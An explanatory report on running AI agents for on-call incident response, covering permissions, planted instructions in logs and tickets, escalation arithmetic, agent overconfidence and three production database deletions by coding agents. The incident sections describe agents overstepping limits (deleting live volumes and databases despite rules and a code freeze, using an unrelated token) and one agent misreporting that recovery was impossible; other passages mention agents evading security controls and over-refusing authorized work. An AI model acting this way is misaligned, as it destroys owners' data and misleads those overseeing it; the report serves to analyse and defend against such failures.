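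Malhotra built an agent in Claude Code to release new features gradually, and Anthropic says it runs with his own permissions. This is close to what Google forbids. The releases are fairly low-risk, because each feature has a flag that can turn it off again and the agent watches for problems as it goes. But the agent can also change anything else Malhotra can, and if it made a mistake elsewhere, the logs might not show whether he or the agent was responsible. With a service account that can adjust only those flags, the agent could do the same job with less risk.

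Microsoft's product combines the two approaches. Its agent has its own identity, and the customer decides separately which resources the agent can reach and whether it has to ask before changing them. If the agent lacks the permissions for an operation, it can ask an administrator to lend it theirs for that one operation. This is convenient, but it gives the agent access that Microsoft designed for a person, and an administrator has to be available to grant it.

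### Text planted in logs and tickets

An on-call agent reads text that strangers can influence. A customer's input may end up in a log, and almost anyone can open a support ticket. If an attacker puts instructions in either, the model may follow them. Budichenko's USENIX slides warn that an agent reading logs could be led to leak passwords or customer data.

The risk of planted instructions is another reason to put limits outside the model. Actus would apply the same checks to a drain whether AI Operator requested it because of a real fault or because of a sentence someone planted in its input. Secrets can also be kept from the model. Anthropic stores the channel agent's credentials elsewhere and adds them to requests at the edge of the network, so the agent never holds a key it could reveal.

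An agent with read-only access can still leak data. Parkinson and colleagues point out that the danger comes from combining private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. An agent can have all three without being able to restart anything. Anthropic blocks outgoing traffic to hosts that the rules don't allow. In Microsoft's review mode, the approval buttons cover only operations on Azure infrastructure. Microsoft notes that the agent can send emails and post messages without them, and offers separate controls for those actions. A customer who relies on review mode alone would leave the agent able to leak data through emails and messages.

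Ordinary pressures are a stronger reason for limits than attackers are. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents exceeded their authority in 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressures and 17.6% of runs with malicious text.

### The unusual incident

The best objection to tight limits is that they leave the agent able to handle only the incidents its owners expected, which a script or a runbook might have handled anyway. The engineer most needs help with strange failures at 03:00.

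Microsoft's experience supports the objection. Its on-call agent began with more than 100 narrow tools and more than 50 specialized agents, and Microsoft found it "competent at the scenarios we’d already encoded and brittle everywhere else." The developers then gave the model two general command-line tools. Microsoft's *Context Engineering Lessons from Building Azure SRE Agent* (sanchitmehta, 2025) reports that the system ended up with five core tools and a handful of general agents, and became more reliable.

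But a broad tool doesn't require broad permissions. Microsoft says the agent can run any Azure command, limited only by the permissions of its identity. With read-only permission, the agent can still investigate an unforeseen failure freely, but it can't act on a conclusion that nobody anticipated. The identity also mustn't be able to assign access roles, because the agent could then use one of the available commands to expand its own permissions.

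A company can also let the limits stretch. Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent hold a small amount of access and borrow more for a short time, up to a maximum its owner has set. Borrowing uses up a budget. The cost depends on how powerful the access is, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration, and on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. If φ is the share of that combination it already has, the multiplier is:

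1 / (1 − φ)

With one of three forbidden properties the multiplier is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses the third outright.

This proposal is untested, and its main example would hinder an on-call agent. It forbids an agent from combining untrusted text, sensitive data, and the ability to change systems or communicate externally in the same session. An agent that had read customers' text and private records to diagnose the checkout could no longer restart it. The company would have to pass the diagnosis to a person, or to a separate system that hadn't read the logs, and check that it contained no planted instructions.

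Security tests often ignore the problems that refusals cause. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging limits by false denials, delay and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent. Letting a model decide on requests at night might not help. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites a test in which models wrongly held back authorized work far more often than they wrongly allowed unsafe work.

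Still, an unusual incident is a bad time to give an agent more freedom. The agent has no track record with that fault, its diagnosis is less certain, and nobody has worked out what a wrong action might damage. When AI Operator reaches its limits, it passes its whole investigation to an SRE, who doesn't have to start again. For the shop, an engineer would have to get up at 03:10 but would already have the evidence, and customers would wait a few more minutes for the checkout to work.

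## Three database deletions by agents and the limits that were missing

Between July 2025 and April 2026, AI agents deleted the live databases of three organizations whose owners then publicly described the incidents. These were coding agents with access to production, not dedicated on-call agents, and none was responding to an alert.

The cases are still relevant to on-call work because each agent took a destructive step on a live system during an ordinary job. One had found a mismatched credential, one had run queries that returned nothing, and one was removing duplicates that were awkward to delete. On-call agents routinely run into obstacles like these.

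### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test copy of its system. It found a mismatched credential and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

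To do that, the agent needed an API token, which works like a password for programs. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single delete request, and nine seconds later the production database and the backups on the same volume were gone. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but a model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted.

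Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could delete volumes. He complains that every Railway token is "effectively root", able to do anything. Giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but that this token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab admits that Railway didn't make the choice obvious.

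Railway's narrower tokens might not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. Abdelwahab describes them as limiting where a token works, not what it can do there. A token for managing the domains of live services would presumably have needed to cover production, so it could still have deleted the production volume. PocketOS needed a token that could only manage domains, but of the options Abdelwahab lists, only the one for third-party apps offers such detailed permissions.

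The request also bypassed a safeguard. Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard could undo the deletion within 48 hours, but the older API route that the agent used deleted the volume immediately.

PocketOS went back into service with the newest backup Crane could recover, which was three months old, so all bookings made since then were missing. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The "30 hours" in his account is how long he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data, not the length of an outage.

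The data still existed because Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say it took 30 minutes once Cooper stepped in, so most of the two days was spent getting the recovery started. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete and says neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a statement.

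Railway has since announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that volume deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours, and Abdelwahab says the company delays the deletion of backups too. Customers still shouldn't rely on the disaster backups. Railway tells them in its current guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, that only copies they have exported themselves survive the deletion of a volume or project, and it still warns on its *Backups* page that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

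### Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent by describing what he wanted in plain language. After nine days the agent deleted the production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. SaaStr says the agent ran destructive commands after its queries returned no results.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and Replit had no way to enforce it. The app also used one database for testing and live use, which SaaStr hadn't realized. Any command the agent ran during development could therefore reach the live data.

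The agent then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin reports that this was wrong and the rollback worked. According to a description quoted by The Stack, Replit's rollback feature covers "any database changes", so the correct answer was in writing. SaaStr calls the agent's claim a lie but also says that the agent couldn't read Replit's internal documentation, so the agent may have made up an answer.

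Lemkin says in Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim. An on-call engineer should do the same, because a company that believes its data is gone may stop looking for a copy or overwrite the one it has.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable in a post quoted by NDTV. He said the company had begun to separate development and production databases automatically. Replit also gave the agent access to the documentation, made restoring easier, and promised a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change anything. SaaStr welcomed these steps but pointed out that users still couldn't enforce a freeze.

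Replit says its agent can no longer modify the production database and reads live data through a replica, a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date.

The agent can still delete live data indirectly. If it removes a column from the development database, Replit removes that column from production too when the user next publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could delete data and waits for the user's approval, so the protection depends on how carefully the user reads them. If the user approves a bad change, Replit's *Data recovery* page offers a way to restore the production database to an earlier point, with seven days of history on one of its plans.

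### DataTalks.Club

DataTalks.Club runs free courses on data and machine learning. On 26 February 2026, its founder, Alexey Grigorev, lost the course platform's database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. He describes the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a second project's website with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a list of the resources it manages, called a state file, and the command "terraform destroy" deletes everything on that list. Claude advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he put them together to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

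He had also just changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and planned to recreate it all. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalls a plan to create about a hundred resources when he expected five or six. He had turned off Claude Code's permission prompts, so the agent began carrying out the plan before he had taken it in. He stopped it and told it to delete only the new duplicates, leave production alone, and show him the list first.

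During the cleanup he copied an archive of his old Terraform folder to the new computer. Claude unpacked it into the working folder, where the old state file replaced the new one. Claude then suggested "terraform destroy" as a simpler way to finish, and Grigorev agreed. What that command would delete had changed during the evening:

| Moment | What the state file listed | What "terraform destroy" would delete |
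|---|---|---|
| Before the deployment | Nothing | Nothing |
| After the interrupted deployment | The duplicates | The duplicates |
| After Claude unpacked the archive | The course platform | The course platform |

Fortune (2026) names a small setup mistake on a new laptop as the root cause. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion happened because the missing file was later transferred from the old computer. Without it, the same command would have removed roughly what Grigorev wanted to remove.

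Grigorev blames himself, not Claude, but says he would never have unpacked the production state file there and then run the command if he had been working by hand. He knew what the archive contained but hadn't noticed that Claude had unpacked it.

When the database was deleted, AWS deleted its nightly snapshots in the same operation. Grigorev upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and got an answer in 40 minutes. AWS had kept a snapshot that he couldn't see in his account. Restoring it took about 24 hours, and one table had 1,943,200 rows. Without that snapshot, he would have permanently lost the data from the older courses.

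He has since turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, so a delete request fails until somebody switches the protection off. He keeps backups outside Terraform's control, and every night an automatic job restores the latest one and runs a query to check that it works. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. Because he works alone, he decided a separate AWS account for production would be more trouble than it was worth.

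### Testing the cases against six limits

All three agents had instructions that should have prevented the deletion. Cursor's agent had rules against running destructive commands unless asked, Replit's was under the freeze, and Claude Code had been told to leave production alone. The table shows what difference limits that work even if the model ignores its instructions would have made. "Stopped" means that the agent would not have deleted the database. "Reduced" means that the agent would still have deleted it, but the owner would have recovered the data sooner or with more certainty.

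| Limit | PocketOS | Replit | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | No effect while the agent could read the stored token | No effect with one shared database | No effect if the agent's account could manage both projects |
| Narrow credential | Stopped, if it allowed only domain changes | Stopped, if the live data had its own database | Stopped, if it couldn't delete the course platform |
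| Dry run | Perhaps stopped, if it identified the volume as production | Stopped only if Lemkin saw it first | Probably stopped, because it would have listed the course database |
| Approval for deletion | Probably stopped | Stopped, because Lemkin wanted no changes | No effect, because Grigorev agreed |
| Delayed deletion | Reduced to a short outage | Little effect if the agent deleted records inside the database | Reduced, saving most of the 24-hour wait |
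| Backups out of the agent's reach | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |

Of the six limits, only a narrow credential could have stopped all three deletions without relying on a person or the agent to notice the mistake in time. At Replit, test and live records would first have needed separate databases, because a credential can't easily be restricted to the test records in a shared one. Grigorev would have needed a clear boundary between his two projects. A separate identity wouldn't have prevented any of the deletions by itself, but it gives a company an account to attach the narrow permissions to.

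Approval is less dependable than the first two cases suggest. Grigorev teaches Terraform, and he still approved the worst command of the night. That weakens the contrast in Railway's changelog between agents and people, who supposedly hesitate before a bad command. Grigorev needed to see a list of what the command would delete. About an hour earlier, a list of a hundred resources from Terraform had made him realize that something was wrong. A dry run therefore makes approval much more dependable, if the software waits for the person to read the output.

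The approval also has to come from a person. Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as typing the volume's name or answering a text message. An agent can easily type a name, so the text message is the better idea, as long as the agent can't read it. Grigorev acknowledges a similar weakness in his deletion protection, which anyone with enough access can turn off from the command line. It would still have stopped the command he approved that night, because that command didn't turn it off.

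Delayed deletion and separate backups only reduce the loss, but a company needs them for mistakes that its other safeguards don't stop. All three owners got their data back from a copy they hadn't counted on. PocketOS had Railway's disaster backups, Lemkin had a rollback that the agent had ruled out, and Grigorev had a snapshot he couldn't see. Keeping a deleted database for a week doesn't help recover a table that an agent emptied without deleting the database.

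The simplest remedy for a coding agent is to keep it away from production, as Replit now does. An on-call agent needs access to production to make repairs, but a company can still deny it permission to delete data. On the night of the checkout incident, the shop's agent might need to restart a service, roll back a change or raise a limit, and none of these requires deleting a database.

An agent can still mistake a deletion for a repair. In May 2026 a Railway customer asked the company's own agent why a database had crashed, the kind of question an on-call agent has to answer. danniel-porto (2026) reports in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that the agent suspected a corrupted volume, replaced it with an empty one, and suggested finding a backup, which the customer did not have. But Railway makes its agent submit destructive changes for review before they take effect,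 and the database was still there. The company's support bot replied that the customer's screenshots showed both changes with the status "Discarded".

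## When the agent should wake a person

An on-call agent escalates when it passes an incident to a person. It can wake someone needlessly, for a problem that it could have handled or that could have waited until morning. It can also wake someone too late, after customers have waited longer than they had to or a bad action has made things worse. A company could eliminate late pages by paging for everything, or needless pages by paging for nothing, so the difficulty is balancing the two errors.

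The agent may also want different things from the person it wakes:

| Escalation for | What the agent has | What the person does | On the checkout night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A plan | Accepts or refuses it | "Raise the pool limit to 150?" |
| A decision | The facts, but no authority to choose | Chooses | "Pause the stock report to free connections for the checkout?" |
| Takeover | No plan it should carry out | Runs the incident | The restart failed and the cause is unknown |

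Google's AI Operator escalates to a person to get approval or to hand over the incident. Somarouthu says the Kiro team's 02:33 incident ended with the engineer reading the agent's brief and deciding what to do next, by typing either "file the escalation" or "address the production bug."

A better model would need fewer approvals and takeovers, but people would still have to make some decisions. The shop's agent could have all the facts about the stock report and still be unable to tell whether the shop would rather lose it for an hour. The shop can settle some of these questions during the day, before an incident happens.

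### A rule for approval

Suppose the agent is about to raise the pool limit at 03:05. Let *p* be the chance that this is the wrong action and *L* the loss if it is. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is *p*·*L*.

If the agent asks first, the shop pays *D*, the cost of the delay while someone wakes up and reads the plan, and *W*, the cost of waking them. The person catches a wrong action with chance *h*, so some of the risk remains, and the total is *D* + *W* + (1 − *h*)·*p*·*L*. Paging is cheaper when

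*p*·*L* > *D* + *W* + (1 − *h*)·*p*·*L*, which simplifies to *h*·*p*·*L* > *D* + *W*

Suppose the failed checkouts cost $1,000 a minute and the engineer takes ten minutes, so *D* is $10,000. Waking the engineer costs $500 in lost sleep and a slow next day. A wrong limit could take down a database that other services share, costing $200,000, and the engineer would catch the error 70% of the time. The agent should then page if *p* is above 10,500 / 140,000, or 7.5%.

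| Situation | *h* | *D* | *L* | Page if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 0.7 | $10,000 | $200,000 | 7.5% |
| The engineer catches half as many errors | 0.35 | $10,000 | $200,000 | 15% |
| The engineer approves almost anything | 0.05 | $10,000 | $200,000 | never |
| The action can wait | 0.7 | $0 | $200,000 | 0.4% |
| The action is easy to undo | 0.7 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 75% |
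| The outage costs five times as much per minute | 0.7 | $50,000 | $200,000 | 36% |

The agent can often act and page a person at the same time. If it can only do one, a more urgent incident gives it more reason to act alone, which is an uncomfortable result but follows from the arithmetic.

The rule also assumes that the engineer never refuses a correct action and that catching a wrong one avoids the whole loss. In practice, the engineer still has to find a better action while checkouts fail. The rule also assumes that delay costs the same whether the plan is right or wrong, although delaying a useless plan loses nothing. Correcting for that lowers the threshold in the example only from 7.5% to 7%. The larger problem is that *L* has to be guessed, because the accident hasn't happened.

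DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive almost the same rule, under which the agent should escalate when its chance of error exceeds the cost of a person's time divided by the cost of a mistake. This is the shop's rule with *h* equal to 1, because they define the right answer as the one the person would have given. That definition is reasonable for predicting which film someone will prefer, but an engineer who was asleep ten minutes ago can be wrong about an incident.

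For a takeover, the person does the work again instead of checking it, so the relevant number is how often they would succeed. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a junior AI agent that can pass its task to a more reliable senior one. If *q* is the chance that the senior succeeds, and the junior's own running costs are left out, the junior should hand over when

*p* > (1 − *q*) + (*D* + *W*) / *L*

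If the engineer succeeds 90% of the time, the shop's threshold would be about 15%. Running costs make an early handover more attractive than a late one, because it avoids the expense of most of the junior's work.

### Whether the agent knows its chance of being wrong

The easiest way to get *p* is to ask the agent. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) includes a prompt that does roughly this, in which the agent labels its confidence in a root cause high, medium or low. The agent defers to the on-call engineers when its confidence about a customer's inquiry is low.

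*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how far an agent's confidence in a fix can be trusted. Agents attempted 100 coding tasks, then another agent running on the same model estimated the chance that each finished fix was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
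| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

When Gemini estimated a near-100% chance that a fix would work, the fix worked only about 20% of the time. Under the shop's rule, an agent that is 99% sure acts alone, so an agent like Gemini would make most of its mistakes without waking the engineer.

Doubts that arose during the work weren't much more useful. In 97% of cases, Claude's confidence fell as it worked, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. An agent that paged someone whenever it became less sure would therefore mostly do so needlessly.

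Newer models have overtaken all three, and coding differs from incident response. But that difference probably makes calibration harder on call. *Diviner* (2026), which describes a diagnostic agent for large infrastructure, points out that coding agents can usually check their work against a repeatable build or test, while incidents offer no such check.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested models on predictions about things like loan applications and hotel bookings, and found overconfidence in 66% of 304 combinations of model and task condition. The models also differed greatly in how readily they escalated. GPT-5-mini tended to act once its chance of being right passed about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano tended to escalate until that chance reached about 91%. A company that switches models could therefore change how often its agent wakes engineers, even if the instructions stay the same.

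Telling a model how bad mistakes are helps somewhat. When the researchers told Qwen3.5-9B that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, it made the right choice 63.9% of the time, up from 62.0%. With extended reasoning as well, it reached 78.8%. After they trained it to work through the calculation, it scored 100%, but only when the prompt included the true accuracy. Without that figure, it used a made-up one and its score fell to about 84%. The training taught the model to apply the rule but not to estimate *p* reliably, and ordinary software can already do the arithmetic.

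A team can correct for overconfidence by recalibrating the agent's estimates against what happened afterwards. If the agent was right in 60% of the cases where it claimed 95%, the team can read 95% as 60%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends this step because it found that stated confidence is useful for ranking cases but isn't a probability. For GPT-5.2 Codex, Kaddour and colleagues could remove nearly all of the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate this way.

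A recalibrated estimate can still be useless. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a predictor that always reports its average success rate. It is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about any particular case. If the shop's agent is right 90% of the time and always reports 90%, *p* is always 10%, and the agent wakes the engineer every time.

Training may eventually improve an agent's ability to predict its own failures. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model on simulated household tasks to predict whether each attempt would succeed. The average gap between its confidence and its results fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and it remained much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An on-call agent with the same training might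 predict that it will do badly on connection pool problems in general, but fail to detect that a particular repair is going wrong.

For now, the agent's record on that kind of fault is a safer source for *p* because it comes from outcomes, though it is a crude guide to any one incident. By the formula for clean incidents, the shop needs 39 in a row to rule out an error rate above 7.5%, which takes about eight months for a fault that occurs 60 times a year.

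### Fixed triggers and the agent's own judgment

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the agent escalate if its chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a set budget. The last two conditions don't need *p*, so they still work when the agent is confidently wrong.

Anthropic gives an example of a fixed rule for its build and test systems. If the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes outside a known deployment window, Claude pages the on-call engineer. Otherwise it records the event in its file of lessons.

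On the checkout night, this rule would page at 03:05, unless the shop counted the half hour after the 02:40 change as a deployment window. In that case, the outage would at first only be noted in a file. The exception is sensible because releases often cause brief errors, but they also cause real outages. Delaying the page by a few minutes during a deployment would be safer than canceling it.

A fixed threshold also misses slow losses. If a 4% failure rate costs $1,000 a minute, a 1.9% rate costs roughly $475 a minute, and the shop would lose nearly $230,000 in eight hours without anyone being paged.

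Anthropic's rule has exact numbers, but Claude could still misapply it because Claude reads it from a text file and applies it itself. Anthropic describes its alerting as deterministic and its escalation as partly deterministic and partly up to the agent. For the most serious conditions, the monitoring software should send the page itself.

The agent's judgment is still valuable because it can notice things nobody wrote a threshold for. In the New Year's Eve case at Anthropic, Claude recognized fraud in what looked like an ordinary software error. A good compromise is to let the agent page earlier than the fixed rule would, but never cancel the rule's page. The shop would get some needless pages, but at $500 each, twenty of them cost as much as one ten-minute delay.

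Another option is to have a second agent check the first. LaunchDarkly, which sells software for releasing features gradually, uses a validator agent that rechecks the evidence and the plan against the original alert, then approves the plan or sends it to a person. But two models can easily make the same mistake. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict, before any work began, whether a task would succeed. The models agreed 87% of the time, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the researchers asked models to look for bugs in the finished fix, the models agreed less often, and 38% of their shared predictions were right. Agreement between models is therefore still a poor reason not to wake an engineer. LaunchDarkly's process also has the on-call engineer review the code at the end.

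### Paging because evidence is missing

Software can check whether an agent has the evidence it needs, even though the agent may not know whether it is wrong. Microsoft Azure uses this idea in CoreSec, a rule-based system without a language model that decides which cable or switch caused a network incident. *The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) explains that each source of telemetry in CoreSec has a fixed role. If an essential source has no fresh data, the check that depends on it abstains. If no check has enough evidence after sixteen minutes, CoreSec names no cause, blocks automatic mitigation and sends the incident to an engineer.

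Azure's previous system added up scores and always named a cause, and it was wrong in 18% to 22% of incidents. CoreSec's error rate is below 1%, and it recently abstained in only 1.5% of incidents. The comparison makes CoreSec look somewhat better than it is, because the engineers who later decided the true cause had often seen its answer. Gaikwad and Pandey acknowledge this and also report that wrongly triggered mitigations fell by 80%, a figure that doesn't depend on those engineers' labels.

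About 60% of the abstentions came from missing telemetry and 39% from conflicting signals. A program can detect both without relying on a model's self-reported confidence.

*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) applies a similar check to a language model that diagnoses faults on Kubernetes. The software rejects the model's report if it lacks the minimum evidence for that type of alert. For a program that keeps crashing, for example, the model must have read both the program's state and its logs. The shop could refuse to let its agent change the pool limit until it has queried the database's current maximum. This would have caught the mistake with the outdated wiki, though it wouldn't prove the diagnosis.

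### Limits on attempts and time

Suppose the agent restarts the checkout at 03:05 and needs five minutes to see whether the restart worked. If it pages an engineer only after the restart fails, the engineer starts five minutes later, which costs $5,000. Paging during the restart costs $500. So if the restart has more than a 10% chance of failing, waking the engineer immediately is cheaper.

After one failed attempt, the chance that the next one fails is almost certainly above 10%. It is therefore reasonable for the agent to page someone after one failed attempt if the outage is expensive, while on a test server it could fail several times first.

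The agent also needs a time limit, because it may investigate indefinitely without attempting anything. ARGUS caps the number of queries and rounds, and its report includes the reason the investigation ended. CoreSec's sixteen minutes may suit a network with many spare paths, but a service that can be down for only 13 minutes a quarter can't wait that long. The clock should start when customers are first affected and stop only when the service has stayed healthy for a while. Otherwise, an agent could stop its own clock by reporting success too early, as agents often do.

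The agent may also fail along with the service it monitors. The Kiro team's agent runs on Kiro's command-line tool, which sends its requests to the models through the service the agent monitors. A serious failure of that service could stop the agent when the team most needs it. ARGUS records a failed connection to its model as a reason for stopping, but its reports appear as replies in a Slack channel, which may not wake anyone.

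It is safer to page a person by default. When an alert fires at 03:00, the monitoring software schedules a page for 03:05. The agent can postpone the page by reporting progress, but only up to a fixed limit. If the agent crashes, the page still goes out. The engineer who answers also needs a runbook and tools that work without the agent.

A large outage can trigger dozens of alerts and start an agent for each, which risks duplicate escalations. The Kiro team's agents share a record of escalations, and the database accepts a new entry only if none exists for that incident. Somarouthu reports that ten agents looking at the same incident therefore file one ticket with the team responsible.

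This works only if the agents can tell whether they are looking at the same incident. If they merge two incidents by mistake, nobody is paged about one of them. The record should also expire if nobody acknowledges the page, or one undelivered message could keep all ten agents from paging anyone.

### What the engineer needs to read first

Engineers told Gaikwad and Pandey that when they get a confident but wrong diagnosis at 3 a.m., they spend twenty minutes disproving it before they can start the real work. At the shop's rate, those twenty minutes cost $20,000, twice the cost of the delay in the paging rule. The engineers preferred a system that reports when it has no answer and shows them where to look. CoreSec's summary lists which sources lacked fresh data, which checks returned no verdict, which parts of the network showed partial signs of trouble, and when each last reported.

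The length of the message matters too. Beth Adele Long, who works on incident response at Adaptive Capacity Labs, says in an interview that an AI's long block of text takes much more effort to evaluate during an incident than a colleague's short statement (Salter, 2026, *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*). Engineers know which colleagues to believe, but she finds AI "often wrong, never in doubt."

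AI Operator posts its whole investigation, and engineers can comment on each step or redirect it. This is valuable as a reference, but someone who has just woken up needs a much shorter version at the top:

| What the engineer needs | What the shop's agent could write |
|---|---|
| The harm now | 4% of checkouts have failed since 03:00 |
| What the agent changed | Restarted the checkout at 03:05. Changed nothing else |
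| The result | Errors stopped for two minutes, then returned |
| What it has established | The connection pool is full and began filling at 02:25 |
| What it doesn't know | Why requests hold their connections so long |
| What it needs | Approve a pool limit of 150, or take over |
| What it is doing meanwhile | Reading logs. It will make no more changes |

The second and last rows matter most if the agent has been acting alone. Without them, the engineer can't tell which symptoms came from the fault and which from the agent, or whether the system will change again while they are reading.

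### Making a 3 a.m. approval more than a click

Budichenko says in his USENIX slides that human approval doesn't work because people rubber-stamp AI suggestions. He gives no data, but Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, which is consistent with his claim. If he is right about the shop's engineer, *h* is close to zero, and the shop pays $10,500 per page for almost no protection.

Slides from a 2019 USENIX talk show a tool that slows engineers down before an emergency action by making them type a number it displays, such as 9000. The number changes after a wrong entry. This prevents a reflexive "yes," but an engineer can copy four digits without reading anything else. Typing the new pool limit and the database's maximum would take no longer and would make the engineer look at the two numbers that matter.

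The engineer also has to be able to judge the plan. In DevOps Paradox, Dhandala's agent writes a code fix and then pages someone to review it. His company's 22 engineers ship half a million lines of code a week and read almost none of it, so the show raises the question of what they are reviewing at 3 a.m. They do review architecture, database indexes and changes to how data is organized, so they could probably judge a fix in those areas. But a half-asleep engineer who has never seen the surrounding code is unlikely to spot a subtle error in a fix.

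An approval request for a mitigation is easier to judge, because the engineer can consider its effects without reading code. The request should show the result of the dry run, how to undo the action, and the best argument against it, which a second agent could write. Kaddour and colleagues describe a small fix to a library catalog that an ordinary AI reviewer rated 85% likely to be correct. A reviewer told to look for problems noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and rated it 25%. The fix failed. The second review would have given an engineer something specific to check.

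Engineers may already be more skeptical of an agent's proposed fixes than of its diagnoses. Senja and colleagues interviewed six on-call engineers about ARGUS, which identified the right cause in all ten of its test incidents. The engineers trusted its diagnoses but doubted its recommended fixes. This skepticism is healthy, but it won't help much if they accept a wrong diagnosis and the fix follows naturally from it.

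A company can measure *h* by slipping plans with known errors into daytime drills and counting how many its engineers reject. If the engineers approve nearly all of these plans, the company should improve the approval requests or stop waking people for them, and it should limit the agent to actions where the company can tolerate mistakes.

### Tane's case for agents as first responders

Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should answer every alert first. He is building a product called polylane on this idea, and he published the essay on 21 August. His argument has five premises:

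1. Only people could investigate alerts, so companies designed their thresholds, runbooks and rotations to ration human attention.
2. Agents can now investigate. Many pages only ever needed someone to read the telemetry and decide that nothing was on fire.
3. Agents also write most of the code, so production changes faster than people can work out what broke.
4. An agent's attention is cheap, so companies should watch many more signals, including ones too weak to justify waking anyone.
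5. An agent that meets something it can't handle will page a person, with the evidence already assembled.

The first three are broadly right, at least for companies whose agents write most of the code. The fourth is attractive because an agent might catch a slow loss like the 1.9% failure rate, but Tane doesn't account for false alarms. If thousands of checks raise 1,000 issues a day and the agent wrongly pages somebody for 1% of them, that person gets ten needless pages a day.

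The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise, and Tane offers little evidence for it. He suggests a trial in which a team gives an agent its noisiest alert for two weeks and counts how often the engineers reach a conclusion the agent didn't. This is a sensible test of the second premise and easy to run. But the noisiest alert is usually a false alarm, so an agent that dismissed everything would do well, and the team would learn nothing about how the agent behaves when an incident is beyond its abilities.

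Tane also wants investigations to end in a code change that an engineer accepts or refuses. During an outage, either someone has to wake up to accept the change or the agent has to ship it without approval. His plan allows automatic fixes too, and these drew the sharpest reply.

### Hochstein's reply

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, replied a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He accepts that some teams will do what Tane proposes and that their agents will fix many incidents, but he is concerned about an incident the agents can't fix.

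He starts by treating on-call work as control, a series of actions that keep a system healthy. A controller has to be complex to handle many different situations, which is why an AI agent could do the job at all. But a more complex controller is also harder for people to understand, and this matters most when it fails. He cites the loss of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as disasters that automation's unexpected behavior contributed to.

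Hochstein then argues that agents are especially hard to predict. He cites a talk by OpenAI about how its agents exploited unknown software flaws to get past security controls, causing incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A colleague who worked this way would seem unreasonable. He expects models to become harder to reason about as they improve.

Agents that repair production need permission to act without a person, and they will eventually meet a fault they can't fix. Tane expects them to page someone at that point, but Hochstein expects them to try a repair, make things worse and try again. In that case, the people who join later have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents did, perhaps while the agents are still making changes.

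This is a forecast, and Hochstein doesn't cite an on-call incident that went this way. The aircraft accidents are at most suggestive, because a flight crew can't pause the aircraft while they work out what the automation did. But he and Tane disagree mainly about whether an agent recognizes when it should stop, and the evidence on overconfidence supports Hochstein. CoreSec shows that a system can stop reliably, but it relies on fixed rules and covers only a narrow set of network faults.

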